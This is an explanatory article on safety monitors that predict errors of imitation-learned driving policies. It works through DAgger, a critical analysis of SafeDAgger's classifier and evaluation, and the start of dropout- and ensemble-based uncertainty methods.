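# Safety monitors that predict errors of imitation-learned driving policies

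## Why a driving policy learned by imitation makes errors, and what a monitor is for

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task by copying recorded demonstrations from an expert. In self-driving research, the machine is usually a neural network that turns sensor input, such as a camera image, into steering and braking commands or a planned path. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call this network the primary policy and the expert the reference policy. The reference policy can be a human driver or a rule-based program with full knowledge of a driving simulator. A primary policy can fail badly in situations missing from the expert's demonstrations, so researchers have added a second model, the monitor, to estimate whether the primary policy is about to make a mistake as the car drives.

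Imitation learning for driving goes back to ALVINN, a small network of the late 1980s that steered using a camera image and range finder data. Developers still train most end-to-end driving systems on fixed recordings of an expert, according to *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026).

### Copying as curve fitting

The expert drives, and the car stores what its sensors recorded in each frame together with what the expert did. Training then adjusts the network to make its actions match. The quantity it minimises is the average squared difference between the two:

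$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left\lVert \pi(\phi_n)-\pi^*(\phi_n)\right\rVert^2$$

Here $\phi_n$ is the sensor input in frame $n$, $\pi$ is the primary policy and $\pi^*$ is the reference policy. On a steering scale from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), a frame where the expert steers 0.10 and the network outputs 0.14 contributes 0.0016.

This kind of average is a poor guide to safety. A policy that is off by 0.02 in every one of 1,000 frames has a loss of 0.0004. A policy that matches the expert in 999 frames and is off by 0.5 in the last has a lower loss, 0.00025, even though a sudden steering error that large could cause a crash at speed. A more serious problem is that all $N$ frames come from the expert's driving, while the network will have to handle frames that result from its own.

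### How a small error grows

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres a second in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide, and the expert never strayed more than 20 centimetres from the centre in the training data. A slight error by the policy leaves the car pointing one degree too far to the right, so it drifts sideways by about 35 centimetres every second. Within a second, the camera records the lane markings from a position the expert never occupied, and training did not determine how the network should respond to such an image. It will probably steer close to straight ahead, since that was correct for nearly every training frame. The car needs to turn firmly back to the left, but the data contain no example of this. The car therefore keeps drifting, and the images differ more and more from those in training. If the car is 1.8 metres wide, it starts with 85 centimetres to spare on each side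 and crosses the line after about two and a half seconds.

Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, found the same problem in a small drone that learned to fly through a forest from a human pilot. The pilot steered around trees early, so most of the recorded flight was straight, with trees off to the side. The learned controller steered less carefully and ended up heading directly at trees from closer than the pilot ever had. Its training data contained no examples of the hard turns it then needed.

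Much larger networks have the same problem. Zhong and colleagues examined SimLingo, a widely used camera-based driving model, and found that collisions account for roughly 80% of the routes it fails in simulation. Moments when a collision is less than two seconds away are rare in its training data but common when it drives. This is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it meets in use. The model's own driving helps to cause it.

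There is a known bound on the damage. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it for a policy that picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the states the expert visits. If each step of a drive costs between 0 and 1, the expected total cost $J$ over $T$ steps satisfies

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

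On each of $T$ steps, the policy has at most an $\epsilon$ chance of making its first mistake. After that mistake it may be in unfamiliar territory and incur the full cost on every remaining step, of which there are at most $T$. The extra cost is therefore at most $T^2\epsilon$. At ten decisions a second, a one-minute drive has 600 steps. With one wrong action in 100,000, the bound is 3.6, and doubling the drive to two minutes quadruples it to 14.4. If mistakes did not compound, the bounds would be 0.006 and 0.012.

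This bound is a worst case. Some problems reach it, but a policy that can return to the middle of the road accumulates far less error. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that a logarithmic training loss reduces the bound's growth to linear in $T$ for a deterministic expert, provided that the same policy is used at every time step and can represent the expert exactly. This result helps little with steering, where actions are continuous. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, construct problems in which the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the controlled system damps out small disturbances by itself. In their simulations, policies that commit to several actions at a time did better. They also prove that plain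 copying works if the expert's data are spread widely enough over the possible states.

### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to collect training data from the states the learner reaches when it drives. The expert drives first, and the learner trains on the recording. Then the learner drives, and for each state it reaches, the expert supplies the action the expert would have taken there. The learner retrains on the old and new data together, and the cycle repeats. In early rounds the expert can take the controls part of the time, so that a bad first policy does not fill the dataset with states a better one would never visit.

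DAgger was tested on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space and a human expert who supplied the steering. When a policy was trained only on the expert's laps, adding more laps did not make it fall off less often, because the laps were all much alike. DAgger added one new lap of about 1,000 frames per round, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off.

The guarantee also improves. The extra cost becomes roughly $uT\epsilon_N$, where $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best available policy on the pooled data and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the length of the drive. But $u$ can be as large as $T$ when a single mistake is fatal, and the guarantee is then no better than before.

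DAgger takes a lot of the expert's time because it needs a label for every state the learner visits. An hour of driving at ten frames a second requires 36,000 labels. A simulator's rule-based driver can supply them easily, but a human can't. The task is also unnatural for a human, who has to steer a vehicle that does not respond. The drone pilots of Ross and colleagues tended to turn too hard because they could not see the effect of their commands. They also reacted late because they could not anticipate the drone's next move, so the researchers let them label recordings replayed at a third of the speed. The method needs data from the situations the learner gets into, including crashes, but the pilots had to prevent those.

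Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, measured the effect in a pilot study in which ten people taught a robot to push one object away from a cluster. With 60 demonstrations for each method, policies trained on DAgger-style labels succeeded 40% of the time, and policies trained on ordinary demonstrations succeeded 60% of the time. This small study of one task doesn't show that DAgger is worse in general, and DAgger was plainly better in the kart game. But the corrective labels were highly inconsistent, which fits what the drone pilots reported.

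Rule-based experts also make mistakes. When Zhong and colleagues rolled forward the plans that a standard simulator expert proposed for the moments before a collision, about 30% still led to a collision.

### What the monitor has to do

A monitor's task is narrower than the expert's. It receives the sensor input, and in some designs also the primary policy's output or its internal representation (the numbers the network computes between input and output). It returns a warning, either as a yes or no or as a score that a threshold converts into one. During training, engineers can compute the deviation, which is the distance between the policy's action and the expert's, because they have both actions. On the road only the policy's action is available, so the monitor has to estimate the deviation. Other monitors predict something else, such as a collision within the next few seconds. Whatever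 it predicts, a monitor with learned parameters shares the policy's weakness, because the drift that takes the car into unfamiliar states may also take the monitor beyond its own training data.

A monitor can reduce the number of labels needed during training, and it can trigger a takeover by a human or backup system. Zhang and Cho's SafeDAgger uses its monitor for both. During training, the learner drives, the monitor marks the states where the learner is probably wrong, and the expert labels only those. A false alarm wastes one label, and a missed state may well turn up again in the next round. When the monitor is used to trigger takeovers, a miss can lead to a crash, a false alarm interrupts a drive that was going well, and a correct alarm is useless if it comes too late.

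Good prediction therefore does not guarantee a useful takeover. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated robot arms by restoring saved moments from a run and trying different responses from each. When the only response was to stop and start again, even a detector that caught every failure immediately would do more harm than good if it raised false alarms on more than 2.0 to 3.3% of successful runs. That range does not apply to cars, because every failure in the study was a robot running out of time, and a collision is much worse. But a driving monitor's usefulness also depends on the response available and on how much of the failure is still avoidable when the alarm sounds.

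### Measuring a monitor

Suppose a test drive has 1,000 frames, and in 50 of them, called failures, the event the monitor should predict is coming. The monitor flags 80 frames, 30 of which are failures.

| | Failure | No failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 900 | 920 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 30 of 80, or 37.5%. Recall is the share of failures that the monitor flags, here 30 of 50, or 60%. The false-positive rate is the share of frames without a failure that the monitor flags, here 50 of 950, or 5.3%. This rate is low even though 50 of the 80 alarms are false, because there are so many frames without a failure.

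All three numbers depend on the threshold. A lower threshold catches more failures but raises more false alarms. Two other measures, AUROC and average precision, cover all thresholds. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random failure gets a higher score than a random non-failure. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor gets 1. Average precision is precision averaged over all levels of recall. Its baseline depends on the data, as Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) point out in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. A monitor that guesses has an average precision roughly equal to the share of failures, which is 0.05 in the example above.

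A small example shows how AUROC and average precision differ. If six frames are ranked from highest score to lowest and only the second and third are failures, each failure outranks three of the four non-failures, so AUROC is 0.75. Precision is 1/2 at the first failure and 2/3 at the second, so average precision is 0.58. The false alarm at the top lowers average precision more than AUROC, and the gap can become very wide when failures are rare.

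Lead time is the time between a monitor's first alarm and the failure. If a car crashes at second 12.0 and the monitor first flagged danger at second 10.6, the lead time is 1.4 seconds. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) counts only alarms in a fixed window before the event, normally two seconds, and gives a missed event a lead time of zero, so that a monitor can't improve its average by missing the hard cases. It also separates frame recall from event recall. A monitor that flags a single frame in the two seconds before a crash has caught the event but missed nearly all of the frames.

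### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

An open-loop test feeds the model recorded sensor data and compares its outputs with the recording. Those outputs don't affect how the recorded car moves. In a closed-loop test, the model drives, nearly always in a simulator, and its actions affect what happens next. Open-loop testing is repeatable and needs few resources, but it cannot measure compounding error because it evaluates the policy only in states the expert reached.

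How well an open-loop test predicts closed-loop driving depends on the score it uses. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published open-loop and closed-loop results for the same planners. Across seven planners, the average distance between the planned and recorded paths had no significant rank correlation with the closed-loop driving score (−0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always went with better driving). UniAD, a well-known end-to-end planner, had the smallest path error of the seven but the second-worst driving score. A newer open-loop score, which checks the planned path for collisions, leaving the road and progress, had a correlation of 0.90 with the driving score across eight planners. Both samples are small, and the newer score still put some planners in the wrong order.

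The choice of test also determines what can count as a failure when evaluating a monitor. Recordings of competent human driving contain hardly any crashes, so an open-loop test needs a substitute, such as a large deviation from what the human did, even though some large deviations are safe. A closed-loop test produces real collisions, in the states that the policy's own errors lead to. It is also the only test in which a tester can hand over the controls after an alarm and see whether the crash still happens.

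## SafeDAgger: a monitor trained to predict deviation from the expert

Zhang and Cho's SafeDAgger keeps DAgger's cycle of driving, labelling and retraining, but adds a monitor, the "safety policy". In every frame, the monitor predicts whether the primary policy is about to steer differently from the expert. The expert labels only the frames that the monitor flags, and also drives in those frames.

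### What counts as an error

The monitor's target is the deviation in a single frame, defined as the squared distance between the two policies' actions:

$$\epsilon(\pi,\pi^*,\phi)=\left\lVert \pi(\phi)-\pi^*(\phi)\right\rVert^2$$

The primary policy controls both the steering wheel and the brake, but Zhang and Cho compute the deviation from the steering angle alone. A threshold $\tau$ then turns it into the label that a perfect monitor would output:

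$$\pi^*_{\text{safe}}(\pi,\phi)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \epsilon(\pi,\pi^*,\phi)>\tau\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here 0 means unsafe and 1 means safe. The experiments use a threshold of 0.0025. The deviation is the squared difference in steering, so this threshold corresponds to a difference of 0.05 on the scale from −1 to 1. If the primary policy steers 0.10 and the expert would steer 0.16, the deviation is 0.06 squared, or 0.0036, and the frame is unsafe. If the expert would steer 0.13, the deviation is 0.0009 and the frame is safe.

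Zhang and Cho chose the threshold from a histogram of the policy's squared steering errors on the training examples, plotted after the first round of ordinary imitation learning. They set it so that 22.3% of the examples would count as unsafe. This procedure doesn't account for how large a steering error a car can survive, which depends on where the car is. An error of 0.06 does little harm on an empty three-lane road but may be enough to hit a car in the next lane. For this reason, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017) object in *DropoutDAgger* that a single threshold will be too strict far from danger or too lax close to it.

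Leaving out the brake can also cause dangerous frames to count as safe. Suppose a slower car is ahead in a straight lane. The expert and the primary policy both keep the wheel straight, but only the expert brakes. The steering deviation is zero, so the frame counts as safe even though the car is about to collide with the one ahead.

Lane changes produce the opposite mistake. The expert is a rule-based program, which Zhang (2019), in *End-to-end Learning for Autonomous Driving*, a doctoral dissertation with a chapter on SafeDAgger, describes in detail. When the program comes up behind a slower car, it moves to the left lane if that is free and tries the right lane only if it isn't. A policy that passed safely on the right would deviate from it and count as unsafe. Timing differences have the same effect. The program computes its steering command as

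$$s=C\left(\theta-\frac{|L_c-L_t|}{w_{\text{road}}}\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the car and the lane, $|L_c-L_t|$ is the distance from the current lane to the target lane, $w_{\text{road}}$ is the width of the road and $C$ is a constant that controls how quickly the car changes lanes. On a three-lane road, the neighbouring lane is a third of the road's width away, so the command jumps by $C/3$ in the frame where the program picks a new lane. Unless $C$ is below 0.15, the jump is larger than 0.05. A policy that makes the same lane change half a second later would then collect a run of unsafe labels for a harmless delay.

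These problems come from the choice of measure, which Zhang and Cho let vary with the task. Zhang mentions the distances to surrounding objects as an alternative. That measure would detect the missing brake, but the monitor would no longer predict disagreement with an expert.

### How the monitor learns

The expert is needed only for the training labels, which come from the expert driving through each frame or answering a query about it. While the car drives, the monitor receives only the processed current frame and outputs a probability that the primary policy's steering is within the threshold.

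Training minimises the binary cross-entropy, a standard loss for yes-or-no predictions. If $y_n$ is the label of frame $n$ and $p_n$ is the monitor's probability that the frame is safe, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[y_n\log p_n+(1-y_n)\log(1-p_n)\Big]$$

Only one of the two terms is nonzero for each frame. For an unsafe frame, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of $-\log 0.1$, or 2.30, and an output of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.22. For a safe frame, an output of 0.1 also gives a loss of 2.30. The loss therefore penalises a confident miss and an equally confident false alarm by the same amount, although the miss can end in a crash. Accuracy would also be a poor measure of such a monitor, because 77.7% of the examples are safe and a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right 77.7% of the time.

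A second threshold turns the probability into a decision. *LazyDAgger* (2021), which builds on the same classifier, describes the rule as a cutoff at 0.5. An engineer more worried about misses than false alarms could hand over control at a lower probability of danger without retraining.

The monitor is a small addition to the primary policy, which is a convolutional network, a type that scans an image for local patterns. The policy takes a colour image of 160 by 72 pixels, passes it through five convolutional layers and outputs the steering angle and whether to brake. During training it also predicts ten facts about the scene, such as whether there is a lane to the left, how far away the car ahead is and where its own car sits in the lane. Zhang and Cho found that a network with these extra tasks easily outperformed one without them. The monitor passes the output of the fifth convolutional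 layer through two fully connected layers and a final step that produces the two probabilities. It adds little computation because it does not process the image again, and it can use whatever the policy's features encode about traffic and bends. But if those features do not represent another car, neither the policy nor the monitor can react to it.

Zhang and Cho expect the monitor to cope better with unseen states than the policy does, partly because it has extra training data but mainly because its task is easier. It might only have to distinguish a crowded road from an empty one, whereas the policy has to compute a steering angle. This idea fits the twenty sample frames they sorted by the monitor's output, which seemed to depend on whether other cars were present and whether the car was entering a sharp bend. Such a rule works well as long as the policy's errors cluster in traffic and bends,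 but it would miss an error on a straight, empty road.

### The algorithm line by line

In the first two of the algorithm's twelve lines, the expert drives to collect a dataset $D_0$ and then a second dataset, $D_{\text{safe}}$, used only for the monitor. Line 3 trains the first primary policy on $D_0$ by plain imitation. Line 4 trains the first monitor on both datasets, using labels computed from that policy's deviations from the expert.

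Lines 5 to 11 form a loop, which ran three times in the experiments. In line 6, the car drives under the "safe strategy", in which the monitor runs on each frame and the primary policy controls the car if the output is safe; otherwise the expert does. Line 7 keeps only the frames flagged as unsafe, with the expert's actions as labels. Line 8 adds them to the earlier data to form $D_i$. Line 9 retrains the primary policy on $D_i$, and line 10 retrains the monitor on $D_i$ and $D_{\text{safe}}$ together. Line 12 returns the last policy and the last monitor.

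Line 7 keeps exactly the frames in which the expert was driving. *Safe Learning of Locomotion Skills from MPC* (2024) likewise describes the method as adding only states in which the expert intervened to the dataset. The labels are therefore the expert's actual actions, and a human expert would never have to steer a vehicle that doesn't respond, as the drone pilots did under DAgger. Zhang adds that the expert often keeps control for longer stretches than under DAgger's random switching, which suits a person better. The takeovers also let a drive continue past the point where the policy alone would have crashed, so each drive covers more of the road.

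Line 10 is necessary because both the monitor's inputs and its labels change whenever line 9 retrains the policy. The inputs are the policy's own features, and the labels depend on how the policy steers. Suppose the retrained policy steers 0.14 in the frame where it previously steered 0.10 against the expert's 0.16. The deviation falls to 0.0004, and the frame becomes safe. The expert's 0.16 is already recorded, so computing the new label doesn't require querying the expert again.

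Zhang and Cho describe the result as an automatic curriculum, in which each round supplies examples of suitable difficulty for the current policy. They also write that the flagged states almost always lie outside the set the expert would reach. Their histogram gives reason to doubt this, because 22.3% of the examples in the first training set were unsafe by their threshold, and all of those came from the expert's driving. A monitor that learns from them will flag familiar but difficult scenes as well as unfamiliar ones.

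### The experiment

Zhang and Cho tested the method in TORCS, an open-source car racing simulator. They redrew the road surfaces to look like highways and used seven tracks for training and three for testing. The tracks differed in road texture, lanes, weather and surroundings. On each training track, the program that served as the expert also drove 40 other cars as traffic. Zhang notes that each of these cars had a random top speed, so there was a lot of overtaking. The expert received the car's exact position, heading and speed and the exact distances to other cars, while the primary policy received only the camera image. The simulation ran at 30 control steps a second, with speeds below 50 miles an hour.

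After the initial training, SafeDAgger ran for three rounds and added 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 flagged frames. DAgger collected up to 390,000 frames in each round, from which Zhang and Cho randomly picked as many for training as SafeDAgger had added in that round. As a baseline, they trained a third policy on growing amounts of the expert's own driving.

Each test consisted of up to three laps on each of the three test tracks, with and without traffic, and ended if the car left the track. The measures were the number of laps completed, the damage per lap from bumping into other cars, and the mean squared steering error.

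The policy trained only on the expert's recordings drove badly alone, and more recordings did not fix this. When the monitor could hand control to the expert, the same kind of policy drove perfectly from the start. The expert was in control 7.11% of the time without traffic and 10.81% with it.

SafeDAgger also improved the policy faster than DAgger. The policy's steering error fell more quickly, and after the third round it drove perfectly without a monitor. The share of time that the monitor handed control to the expert fell from round to round, but much more slowly for policies trained with DAgger. The test was closed-loop but small, with nine laps per policy in each traffic condition, and it used one simulator and one expert.

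In all these runs, the monitor predicted the deviation in the current frame and the expert took over at once. A human can't take over that quickly, so Zhang and Cho trained another monitor to predict the deviation one second ahead. At 30 steps a second, this means giving each frame the label of the frame 30 steps later. They report a similar trend, without figures, and conclude that the method is realistic for practical use. At 50 miles an hour, a car covers 22 metres in that second. Elsewhere in the dissertation, Zhang allows six seconds for a human to retake the wheel, bring the car back to the middle of its lane and restart the self-steering.

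### How many labels the monitor saved

*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Simulated Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2017), a conference version of the work, reports that DAgger used up to 39 times as many labels as SafeDAgger. That ratio is for the third round, in which DAgger could collect 390,000 frames, compared with 10,000 for SafeDAgger. In the first two rounds, the ratio was at most 13. Over all three rounds, it was at most about 17 (1.17 million labels compared with 70,000).

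Even 17 overstates SafeDAgger's advantage, because DAgger as tested here collected up to 390,000 labels a round and used no more than 30,000. The learner drove alone in those rounds, so the expert's labels did not affect the drive. The experimenters could have picked the random frames first and queried the expert only about those, which would have produced the same policy with as few labels as SafeDAgger. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) presents a method in which the learner completes a whole episode before the expert labels a selected part of it.

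The experiment does support the narrower claim that flagged frames are better training material than random ones. When each policy received 70,000 new examples, the SafeDAgger policy improved faster. SafeDAgger has a further advantage when the expert is human, because its labels come from real driving, whereas an expert labelling a recording afterwards has to steer without feedback.

However, counting labels leaves out the time a human expert would spend waiting. If the monitor flags 10% of frames, collecting 30,000 flagged frames takes 300,000 frames of driving, or 2.8 hours at 30 frames a second. The expert would drive for only 17 minutes of that time but would have to be ready to take over throughout.

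### The 2016 and 2017 versions

The two versions report the same experiments and numbers. In the later version, published in February 2017, Zhang and Cho changed "autonomous driving" in the title to "simulated driving" and renamed the safety policy the "safety classifier". The new name is more accurate because the monitor never chooses an action. They also added a discussion of earlier methods that query the expert selectively, including one that bases the decision to query on the distance between states.

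In both versions, the text says that line 6 of the algorithm selects the frames, but line 7 does, which could confuse a reader reimplementing the method. The appendix of the 2016 version also describes safe frames as 0 and unsafe frames as 1, the reverse of the definition, and the dissertation repeats the reversal.

The 2017 version also compares the monitor to a value function. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, a value function gives the reward a policy can expect from a given state onwards. Zhang and Cho argue that the monitor returns exactly this value if the only reward comes at the end of a drive and equals 1 when the policy has acted just like the expert. The comparison is loose because the value would depend on all later frames, while the monitor's label depends on one frame.

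To drive by itself, the monitor would have to score the state that follows each possible action and pick the action with the safest result. Both versions rule this out because it would require a model of how the car and its surroundings respond, which the method doesn't have. Zhang adds that steering is continuous, so even a monitor that took the action as an input would need a computationally intensive search in every frame.

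### Misses that never reach the training data

Line 7 discards every unflagged frame, so the monitor cannot learn from the deviations it misses. Suppose the car drives 100,000 frames and the primary policy's steering is outside the threshold in 8,000 of them. If the monitor flags 10,000 frames, 6,000 of them correctly, line 7 discards the 2,000 it missed.

| | Policy outside threshold | Policy within threshold | Expert labels |
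|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 88,000 | 0 |

In the 4,000 false alarms, the expert's action shows that the policy would have steered acceptably, and retraining teaches the monitor not to raise an alarm in such frames. In the 2,000 misses, the policy drove and nobody asked the expert for an action, so line 7 discards the frames without a label. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) notes, in describing a successor method, that the true deviation is available whenever the expert drives, since the policy's action is easy to compute. The monitor's prediction can't be checked this way while the policy drives.

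Retraining therefore corrects false alarms but not misses, which pushes the monitor to raise fewer alarms. The correctly flagged frames may do little to offset this, because line 9 trains the primary policy on them before line 10 recomputes their labels, and by then many will count as safe. The separate dataset $D_{\text{safe}}$ works against this effect because the policy never trains on it, but it contains only states that the expert reached.

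This makes one result harder to interpret. Zhang and Cho suggest that the expert's share of the driving fell because the policy improved on difficult cases, but a monitor that was becoming less sensitive would produce the same decline. The policy clearly improved, since it ended up driving perfectly on its own, but we can't tell from the decline how much each cause contributed.

If the monitor misses an error that makes the car drift, the deviation will often grow until a later frame sets off the alarm. The expert then steers back, and the recovery enters the dataset. A missed error adds nothing to the dataset if it causes no harm or if the car crashes before any alarm.

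Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues (2025), in *ASkDAgger*, address the same gap in robots that ask a human teacher for help. When a robot does not ask, nobody records whether its action was right. Their remedy is to add some queries at random. If the alarm catches a share $\sigma$ of the failures and the robot also asks with probability $p$ regardless of the alarm, the teacher can expect to see a share

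$$\sigma+p(1-\sigma)$$

of all failures. For an alarm that catches 75% of failures and random queries at 10% of steps, this is 77.5%. That is a small gain, but the random queries also produce labelled examples from the steps without an alarm, which help to estimate how many failures the alarm misses. In the table above, labelling a random 1% of the unflagged frames would cost 900 labels and turn up about 20 misses.

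Luijkx and colleagues use the labels to keep adjusting the threshold, with simulated labels for the steps where the robot did not ask. In a test with handwritten digits, the system held recall close to each of nine targets between 10% and 90%. In simulated robot-arm tasks, it held recall near a target of 90%, with random queries at 20% of steps. These results show that the correction is feasible, but not how well it would work for SafeDAgger's classifier, because their alarm depends on the policy's own uncertainty.

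If the monitor flags nothing, line 7 keeps no frames, both models retrain on old data, and learning stops. Something similar may have happened with *LazyDAgger*, which Firouzkouhi and colleagues left out of their comparison because in pilot runs it often failed to query the expert and stopped improving. They do not say why, and LazyDAgger's rules differ from SafeDAgger's in other ways.

### The disputed link to DAgger's guarantee

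Zhang and Cho write that SafeDAgger inherits much of DAgger's theoretical guarantee if the threshold $\tau$ rises gradually, because once $\tau$ exceeds every deviation, SafeDAgger becomes DAgger with the learner doing all the driving. They are right that the learner would do all the driving, since a correct monitor would classify every frame as safe and never hand over. But line 7 keeps only flagged frames, and there would be none, so the dataset would not grow, whereas DAgger would label every frame.

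A low threshold doesn't produce DAgger either. At $\tau=0$ nearly every frame counts as unsafe, so the expert drives almost all the time and line 7 keeps almost every frame, which amounts to ordinary imitation learning with more recordings. DAgger needs expert labels for frames in which the learner was driving, and SafeDAgger as written collects none at any threshold.

The claim reappears in the 2017 version and in the dissertation, where Zhang makes two further statements that conflict with the definition. One is that lowering $\tau$ would make the monitor hand over less often. By the definition, a lower $\tau$ makes more frames unsafe and leads to more handovers. The other is a formula for the number of labels in each round:

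$$C^{\text{SafeDAgger}}_i=O(\tilde\tau)\,C^{\text{DAgger}}_i,\qquad \tilde\tau=\frac{\tau}{\max_s \epsilon(\pi,\pi^*,\phi(s))}\le 1$$

According to this formula, the number of queries rises with the threshold and approaches DAgger's when $\tau$ equals the largest deviation, but at that point line 7 would keep nothing. All three statements imply that a higher threshold means more queries. Reversing the inequality in the definition would not restore the link to DAgger, because the expert would then do all the driving at a high threshold.

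The claim does hold for SafeDAgger\*, a variant that Menda and colleagues used. In this variant, the true deviation from the expert determines whether the policy or the expert drives, and the expert labels every visited state. With a high enough threshold, SafeDAgger\* becomes DAgger. It needs the expert's action in every frame, so it saves no labels. Menda and colleagues accepted this because they were not trying to reduce queries, and they describe SafeDAgger's monitor as an approximation to the SafeDAgger\* rule.

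The guarantee depends on data that SafeDAgger does not collect. Ross and colleagues bound the learner's average error over the states that the learner itself visits, and they require the expert's average share of the driving to approach zero as the rounds continue. SafeDAgger's new examples come from flagged states, where the expert is driving, so a policy could fit all of them and still make errors in states that the monitor did not flag.

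A perfect monitor would provide a guarantee of a different kind, since the deviation in every unflagged frame would be at most 0.0025. With an imperfect monitor, let $m$ be the share of unflagged frames that are misses. Two steering commands can differ by as much as 2, so the deviation in a missed frame can reach 4, and the average over unflagged frames is at most

$$0.0025+4m$$

If one unflagged frame in 100 is a miss, the bound is 0.0425, or 17 times the threshold. This bound assumes an error of 4 for each miss, and real errors would usually be far smaller. But a guarantee for SafeDAgger would require a limit on the monitor's misses in the states the car reaches after each retraining, and Zhang and Cho do not provide one. They kept the threshold fixed in their experiments, and the policy still learned to drive perfectly.

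### The missing precision and recall

Zhang and Cho do not report the monitor's precision or recall. They could easily have computed both, because the expert was a program and the steering error they report already requires the expert's action in the frames where the primary policy drives.

The published numbers allow a wide range of values for the monitor's recall. In traffic, the monitor gave the expert control for 10.81% of the driving time on the test tracks. If 22.3% of the test frames were unsafe, as in the first training set, recall was at most 10.81 divided by 22.3, or 48%, even with no false alarms. The share of unsafe frames may have been lower on the test tracks, since the roads were different and the expert's takeovers kept the car out of dangerous situations. But if it was similar, the monitor missed at least half of the unsafe frames, and the car got through the tests because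 most steering errors of that size are harmless.

The perfect laps are a result for the whole system, including the expert. The expert had exact knowledge of the simulator and took over within a single frame, so it could make up for many late or badly chosen alarms. A useful control would have been to let the expert drive for the same 10.81% of the time at random moments, but Zhang and Cho report no such test. If the car had still completed its laps, that would have shown that the monitor's choice of moments contributed little.

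On a real road, the reserve driver would have to be a person or another driving system. If another system could reliably handle the situations where the primary policy fails, it would be unclear why the primary policy should drive at all. A person would have to stay alert and would need time to react. Zhang also concedes that the monitor might hand over control most of the time, which would defeat the purpose of learning to drive. In the slides for their conference talk, Zhang and Cho list real-world evaluation as future work.

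Some later robotics research tests the alarm separately from the learning. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) also uses an alarm to bring in the expert, and one of its experiments measures how accurately and how quickly the alarm detects failures.

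## DropoutDAgger, EnsembleDAgger and HG-DAgger: asking whether a state is familiar

SafeDAgger's monitor may fail in the same unfamiliar states as the policy. Zhang and Cho expect it to do better there because it has a separate training set and because telling safe from unsafe is simpler than steering. Both reasons are partly convincing for roads that resemble the training roads, but the monitor still has no way to recognise a new kind of road. Three later methods, DropoutDAgger, EnsembleDAgger and HG-DAgger, are meant to provide one.

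### Why separate data and a simpler task are not enough

The separate set and the policy's first dataset both come from the expert's driving. Zhang and Cho note that an engineer could instead hold back part of the original recordings. A network usually makes smaller errors on frames it has trained on, so a monitor that learned only from those frames would underestimate the policy's errors. Held-back frames improve the estimate, but only for familiar kinds of road. In later rounds the monitor also learns from states the policy drifted into, but the policy trains on the same frames.

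The argument from simplicity is better. A simple rule takes fewer examples to learn and can hold where there are no data. If the policy errs mainly in traffic, it will probably err in traffic on a road with darker asphalt too. The perfect laps on SafeDAgger's three unseen test tracks fit this. But the rule holds on a new road only if errors there have the same causes as on the old roads, and data from the old roads can't establish that.

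The monitor's input adds to the problem because it consists of the policy's own features, which may leave out any visual detail that did not matter on the training roads.

Suppose a monitor has learned from 1,000 highway frames, and its outputs match how often the policy was right in each kind of scene.

| Scene | Frames | Policy outside threshold | Monitor's probability of "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
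| Traffic or a sharp bend | 200 | 180 | 10% |
| Straight, empty road | 800 | 20 | 97.5% |

With a cutoff at 50%, this monitor is right in 960 of the 1,000 frames. Suppose the car then reaches roadworks, where temporary yellow markings shift the lane to the left but the old white lines are still visible. The policy follows the white lines and steers 0.00, but the expert would steer −0.12. The deviation is 0.0144, almost six times SafeDAgger's threshold. Because the road is straight and there are no other cars, the monitor still returns 97.5% for "safe". If the policy is outside the threshold in 70 of 100 such frames, the monitor misses all 70, and its accuracy drops from 96% to 30%. A cutoff strict enough to catch these errors would also raise an alarm on every straight, empty road.

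The 97.5% is the share of straight, empty training frames in which the policy was right. It does not measure how closely the roadworks resemble those frames.

### Dropout sampling and ensemble disagreement

An ordinary steering network outputs one action per image, with no indication of how strongly the training data constrains that action. Dropout sampling and ensembles both measure uncertainty by producing several actions for the same image and computing their spread.

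Dropout is a training technique that switches off each of a network's units with probability $d$ at every step. Menda and colleagues' DropoutDAgger also uses dropout while the policy acts. It runs the network $N$ times on the same input, with a different random selection of units switched off each time, to get $N$ actions. The fewer similar inputs the training data contain, the more scattered these actions should be.

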